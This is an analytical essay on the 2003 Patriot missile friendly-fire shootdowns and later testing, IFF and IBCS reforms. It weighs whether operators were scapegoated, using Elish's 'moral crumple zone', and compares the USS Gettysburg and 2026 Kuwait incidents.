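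In its 2017 report, DOT&E listed better identification and fewer false tracks among the aims of PDB-8, and both bear directly on the shootdowns. False tracks evidently still needed attention 14 years after soldiers in Kuwait complained about them. In its 2018 report, DOT&E judged PDB-8 comparable to or better than its predecessor in effectiveness and said the results had supported sending it to units. It also found that long-standing training weaknesses continued, along with new problems in how soldiers and equipment worked together.

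"Complex engagements" could mean telling friendly aircraft from missiles or fighting several kinds of enemy missile at once. The training findings therefore support Hawley's general complaint but don't prove that crews kept firing on friendly aircraft.

In 2017 he wrote more directly that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for. He credited the Army with accepting that the system is not always right. But courses were not much longer than before, most of the new material had been added to old curricula, and operators still left the job before they became proficient.

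Two of DOT&E's unanswered requests suggest that the tests may have understated the problem. It wanted flight tests in which crews would not know when to expect a target missile. It also wanted the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with many different aircraft, the conditions in which the 2003 crews had failed. DOT&E first made the second request in 2005 and was still making it in 2017.

### Friendly fire in combat since 2003

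Recent friendly-fire cases are little help in judging whether the reforms worked. Associated Press' *2 US Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea* (2024) reported the apparent friendly-fire loss of an F/A-18, but no Patriot was involved. In 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* (2026) carried an official statement blaming Kuwaiti air defences. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) then cited a report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down.

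In August 2024, Ukraine investigated whether a Patriot had shot down one of the country's own F-16s. This case is more relevant, but Ukrainian crews have different rules and training from US crews, so even a confirmed shootdown would be better evidence about the equipment than about the US Army's reforms.

### Identification and training now

Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF, is the successor to the Mode 4 system that performed badly in Iraq. It was slow to reach Patriot. The Defense Science Board heard a briefing on it in February 2004, but the Army could not test it with PDB-6.5 in late 2008 because the Federal Aviation Administration was worried about some of the signals the equipment could send. The Army responded by disabling the equipment's ability to send them, and PDB-8 was meant to improve Mode 5 further.

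A better code would not have helped the Tornado if its transponder had lost power. In such cases a Patriot crew needs another source of information, and the Army's main way to provide one is now the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS).

IBCS connects Patriot radars and launchers to other radars and to command centres on a single network. Soldiers in those centres can see the combined picture and direct the engagement, so a battery does not have to depend on its own radar. This is close to what the Defense Science Board wanted.

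The Army split the system's main operational test in two in 2022 because of known software faults, and found more during the first part, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* from that year. DOT&E's full assessment, issued in March 2023, is classified. In its 2024 article on the programme, DOT&E was still telling the Army to complete and demonstrate the corrections. The follow-on test culminated in a missile flight test on 2 October 2025, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*. A successful flight test shows that the network can guide a missile to a target, but it does not show that the operators would recognise a friendly jet.

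A new Patriot radar, designed to cover all directions and work through IBCS, is less far along. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, covering 2025, calls it "not currently suitable" because of its low reliability and the time needed to set up and move it. DOT&E also lacked the data to judge how well the radar would survive anti-radiation missiles.

Methods of testing crews have improved. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* describes feeding realistic targets into live Patriot batteries so that operators experienced a simulated full-scale conflict. But less information about their training is now public. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has articles on IBCS and the new radar among the Army's programmes, but no separate one on Patriot. The 2018 criticism of training may be out of date, but no comparably clear public finding shows that the Army has fixed the problem.

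According to the introduction to the 2025 report, measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is more important than ever, and surveys are often the only way to do it. Hawley warned in 2007 against relying on surveys alone, because operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". For example, a crew that trusts a wrong symbol would have no reason to mention it in a questionnaire.

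## Whether the operators were made scapegoats

In tests after 2003, soldiers made similar errors despite having newer software and two disasters to learn from, which makes it harder to justify singling out the 2003 operators. But the operators were scapegoats only if someone blamed them and others escaped blame as a result. The word "scapegoat" usually implies that this was deliberate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has proposed the term "moral crumple zone" for misplaced blame that can happen without anyone intending it.

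### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, except that here the technology is protected and the human is harmed.

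Elish develops the idea mainly from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge for the critical water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks, but early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the automatic controls stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall, and the pilots stalled it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

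Before the Air France crash, the rules had already partly settled who would be blamed. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does that and the aircraft then crashes, only the pilot can be found to have failed. The Army's requirement for "positive human control" of Patriot could work similarly. If having a soldier at the console is enough to satisfy it, a wrong shot can easily look like that soldier's failure.

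Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians who operated it. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the company. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

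She writes about public perceptions of blame, not military discipline, and does not discuss Patriot, but her definition can be tested against the shootdowns. It fits only if blame fell on people who had little control, and if that blame made the technology, or the people responsible for it, look better than the evidence allowed.

### Who took the blame

| Party | Who blamed them | Control over the outcome | Known consequence |
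|---|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's airmen | Military officials and the press, early on | None over a transponder fault they could not detect | The RAF board later rejected the suspicion |
| Crew that fired on the Tornado | Neither country's inquiry | A decision to fire, made in about a minute from one wrong symbol | None |
| Crew that fired on the F/A-18 | Central Command, for a mistaken identification | Little, if readying the launchers fired them automatically | None |
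| Tactical director | An Army board, reportedly, and a naval commander | The order to ready the launchers, and a few seconds to stop the missiles | A recommended reprimand, outcome unknown |
| Commanders | The RAF board, without names | The rules, the routes and the use of automatic mode | None known |
| Software and training developers | Hawley and the RAF board, without names | Years of decisions about criteria, displays and courses | None known |
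| Raytheon | Critics in the press and White's family | The design, to requirements the Army had accepted | A lawsuit that a judge dismissed |

The two airmen in the Tornado fit Elish's description best. They were not operating Patriot, but her paper also covers people outside the automated system. She suggests that Google's self-driving test cars may have helped cause some collisions by driving more cautiously than people expected, while the drivers of the other cars were blamed.

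The timing fits too. Within days, Echo Battery, which later shot down White, had heard that the Tornado's two dead crewmen were at fault. In February 2004 Riggs was still citing published reports that they had failed to turn on their IFF. The RAF board's finding that they had turned it on did not come out until May, almost 14 months after their deaths.

The false story that the airmen were to blame for the first shootdown may have been harmful as well as unfair, because a Patriot crew that believed it would have less reason to doubt its own screen. It probably had little effect on Echo, whose soldiers already had reason for doubt after watching false tracks for weeks. But the story protected Patriot's reputation during the ten days between the shootdowns, when a warning about the system would have been most useful.

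The soldiers who fired on the Tornado were not made scapegoats. Both countries' investigators cleared them, but the American account was less critical of Patriot than the British one. Central Command traced the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, and American Forces Press Service's report of its conclusions mentions no fault in Patriot. Because the failed part was in a British aircraft, Patriot could appear sound without anyone blaming its crew.

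Central Command's summary on the F/A-18 comes closer to making the operators take the blame for the system's failures. It describes their growing confidence but not why they were fooled, so a reader of it alone could easily conclude that the problem was human error. But in the same month, the Army acknowledged both the false symbols and the poor training in its report to White's family.

### Why the press blamed the machine

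Elish says news coverage plays a large part in forming a crumple zone, but much of the coverage of the shootdowns criticized Patriot. The Los Angeles Times, which had run the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error" in 1979, ran the headline "Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing" in April 2003. In 2004 The Register attributed the Tornado's loss to a "system error", and in 2005 MIT Technology Review introduced its article with the words "Raytheon's troubled Patriot missile".

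One likely reason is that reporters could call well-informed critics such as Postol, Cirincione and Coyle. As in the Therac-25 case, experts had examined the machine before the public heard of the accidents, although the critics had mostly studied whether Patriot could hit missiles.

Coverage of the Tornado was less consistent because many early reports cast suspicion on its crew. But the official findings later gave little support for blaming either the airmen or the soldiers who shot them down.

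### The tactical director

An Army board reportedly recommended a reprimand, which is the best evidence that somebody tried to blame an operator. The board had criticised training, command attitudes and blind faith in technology, problems that had developed over many years. Yet the only individual sanction known to have come out of its work was for an officer who had a few seconds to act. No similar recommendation is known against whoever decided to leave the batteries in automatic mode with their launchers on standby.

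The director's position resembles that of the Air France pilots, who in Elish's view had enough information to react, but the system had left them poorly placed to use it. According to Hawley, the board likewise found that there was enough evidence to stop the missiles after launch. If so, that explains why an investigator might blame this officer. It is less tempting to blame an operator who plainly could not have known about a fault, such as a Therac-25 technician, than one who might have known but had very little time.

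In other respects the reprimand does not fit the scapegoating explanation. It could hardly have shielded Patriot from public blame, because the board's reports are classified and Hawley described the recommendation in print about 14 years after the shootdown, to defend the officer. It was also unlikely to shield Patriot inside the Army, because the same board had condemned the training and the trust placed in the system.

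The officer may still have been treated unfairly, but the Army did not just punish one person. It also changed the rules of engagement, the software and the training. The remaining complaint is that the blame was out of proportion, because the officer may have been penalized personally for a mistake made in seconds, while decisions made over many years drew general criticism.

### What White's father wanted

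In February 2004, before either investigation had reported, Dennis White told Riggs he worried that low-ranking soldiers might become scapegoats for technical problems. White, a former Air Force pilot who had flown cargo aircraft during the Vietnam War, said the soldiers "were doing their level best under a very trying condition." He felt deep compassion for them and wished he could talk to them, though he did not know whether he could put their hearts at rest.

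He had not changed his mind when the findings came out that December. He told The Washington Post that he did not want punitive action and did not hold "these young men" responsible, because he knew from his own service what the pressures of combat can do.

He sympathized with the soldiers but not with the institution. He had told Riggs that pretending the problem did not exist would lead to the deaths of other parents' children. White's widow later sued Raytheon rather than the soldiers.

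White's father had not seen the evidence against the tactical director, so his forgiveness does not settle whether that officer made a culpable mistake. It does remove one common explanation for scapegoating, that the bereaved demand someone to blame. His fear seems not to have come true for the low-ranking soldiers, since no public source reports any penalty for them and the recommended reprimand was for an officer.

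### Commanders and developers

People who had more control than the operators over the conditions of the shootdowns also seem to have faced no personal consequences. No sanction against a senior commander, a training developer or anyone who approved the classification criteria appears in the published findings, the court ruling or the news reports of the time. This is limited evidence, because a private reprimand would be no easier to trace for a colonel than for a tactical director.

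Commanders had other options, such as keeping a battery without a data link out of action or taking the batteries out of automatic mode. A commander who rejected these options to protect troops from ballistic missiles might have acted reasonably. The public cannot judge, because no inquiry has published who considered them and why they decided against them.

Hawley, the operators' firmest defender, writes that the Army had committed "all the classic 'sins'" of automation, but he does not name anyone responsible. If his account of 1992 is right, at least some system and training developers had a chance to reconsider years before any lieutenant had to decide in a minute whether to fire. He does not explain why they ignored him.

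Hawley also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", meaning that the system made them unavoidable. This is a good defence of the crews, but it is harder to reconcile with his criticism of the Army, because an organisation can't be blamed for failing to prevent the inevitable. The two positions are consistent only if the system made the accidents inevitable but the Army could have built or used a different one. On that reading, the people who decided how and where to use automatic mode are responsible, rather than those who fired.

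### Raytheon

Raytheon came closest to using the operators as a crumple zone when it defended itself against the lawsuit by White's widow. Elish describes the certification of autopilots as partly a "liability shield", and Raytheon's list of the soldiers' failings would have protected the company in a similar way if it had persuaded a jury.

A court dismissed the lawsuit against Raytheon on state secrets grounds before a jury could consider the company's product or its argument that the soldiers were at fault. The dismissal therefore cleared neither Raytheon nor the soldiers.

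Raytheon could also argue that the blame should be shared, because the Army had accepted the design, chosen the doctrine and trained the crews. Blaming only Raytheon would have been as one-sided as blaming only the tactical director.

### Whether anyone answered for the deaths

A different reading is that the operators were not scapegoats because nobody was held to account at all. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four obstacles to accountability for computer systems:

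- many people contribute to the system, so no one person seems responsible
- people treat errors in software as a fact of life
- people blame the computer
- companies own software without being liable for what it does

All four have counterparts in this case. The British defence minister, Ivor Caplin, was right that no single cause was to blame, but an accident with eight contributory factors can leave eight sets of people each responsible for a small share. False tracks had been an everyday nuisance for Patriot crews before the war. The press could blame "system error". No court established whether Raytheon was liable for its design.

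Nissenbaum treats accountability as answerability, which does not require punishment. By that standard, Britain did better than the United States. The Ministry of Defence published a list of causes that included the RAF's own faults, a minister answered for it in Parliament, and a coroner examined the deaths in public. The American public got short statements of Central Command's conclusions and a general promise of improvements, while most of the Army's self-criticism stayed in internal papers.

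Not punishing anyone is defensible, because people who expect punishment hide mistakes, and an organisation can't correct mistakes it doesn't hear about. But this argument depends on the organisation explaining what it has learned, and in the F/A-18 case the public saw the leniency and very little of the explanation. Some secrecy was justified because the weapon was still in service. It is much harder to see how an enemy would have benefited from knowing which headquarters approved the self-defence rules, or what it thought of them afterwards.

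The public evidence supports this reading better than the claim that the Army made scapegoats of its operators. The reading would have to change if records showed that a general issued the reprimand, because the person with the least time to decide may then have been the only one punished.

### How later writers share out the blame

In his preface to Hawley's 2017 paper, Scharre attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures", and an article by The Cove finds no single cause for the Tornado's loss. Both descriptions match the record. Scholars generally agree that training and design were at fault, but much of that agreement depends on one well-placed witness, Hawley, because Scharre's own books and papers, like Ding's, rely heavily on him.

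Less careful retellings have shifted the blame. The National Interest's *Fact*, summarising Lambeth's history, reports that the British ultimately blamed the Tornado's IFF. It attributes the claim that Patriot mistook the jet for a missile to an "unofficial account", although this was an official British finding. A reader of this version would put most of the blame on the aircraft.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 444* has the opposite emphasis and describes airmen who fired on the recommendation of an AI system developed by Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. It also wrongly places the battery in the US Air Force rather than the Army. Whether Patriot's software counts as AI depends on the definition, but the label could suggest that the machine had learned to misjudge aircraft, when people had written the criteria that the Tornado met. The database's heading for The Washington Post's report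 on the F/A-18 describes White as dying "upon approval to fire", although nobody knowingly gave that approval if Hawley is right.

### USS Gettysburg

The Navy assigned fault very differently after one of its ships shot down an F/A-18. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, mistook returning jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. It launched two missiles in about a minute. The first hit a jet, and both airmen ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet.

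The circumstances of the Gettysburg shootdown were similar to those of 2003. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working that night. The ship's data link also kept dropping out, and the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships as well, and has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in the Aegis system.

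The investigators nonetheless held the captain, Justin Hodges, responsible. They judged the decision to shoot wrong given "the totality of information available" and neither responsible nor prudent, though they accepted that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Army board reportedly applied a similar standard to the tactical director, and Hawley's objection about hindsight could apply to Hodges's case too. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

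But a captain has far more control than a Patriot tactical director. The investigators thought Hodges could have understood and reduced the problems with both the equipment and the crew before that night. A director at a battalion command post could not have rewritten the Army's training or Patriot's software. The investigators acknowledged, though, that some of the decisions that narrowed Hodges's options were outside his control.

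The Navy's public summary shows how operators might absorb the blame for a system's failures even after a thorough investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the strike group's shootdown to too little joint training, sailors who did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the group. It mentions neither the IFF nor the data link. Anyone who read only that page would think that people had failed and the equipment had worked. The full investigation and the Navy's briefing to reporters did discuss the equipment, so the summary may have left it out only because it condensed 152 pages into a paragraph.

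Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted fault in writing, which no commander is known to have done over the Patriot shootdowns. Marine Corps Times quotes him as writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the carrier's group. The Navy told reporters that it had taken action against all the operators involved, but it removed their names and any penalties from the published report. So the Navy seems to have punished more people than the Army did, but it was about as secretive about who they were.

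Investigators found that the airmen were upset about an apparent lack of accountability, as White's father was, and also because they saw nobody acting to prevent another such shootdown.

### Kuwait in 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. The Kuwaiti Army's first statement, quoted in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), said only that several US warplanes had crashed. The same day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" as a whole, without naming a weapon or a crew, and said the cause was under investigation.

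On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, and recalled the 2003 shootdowns. But it also cited a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired. If the Journal was right, the comparison with the Patriot shootdowns was mistaken. Suspicion of the Patriot was premature, as early suspicion of the Tornado's crew had been in 2003.

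Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still cited only CENTCOM's March statement for the three losses. Until investigators publish more, nobody can use the case to compare how fairly operators are treated.

The US military was quicker to acknowledge its role in another loss in the region. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that the military said on 6 December that an American aircraft had brought down an F-16 two days earlier. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Also on 6 December, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", which could cover a mistake by a person or a computer.
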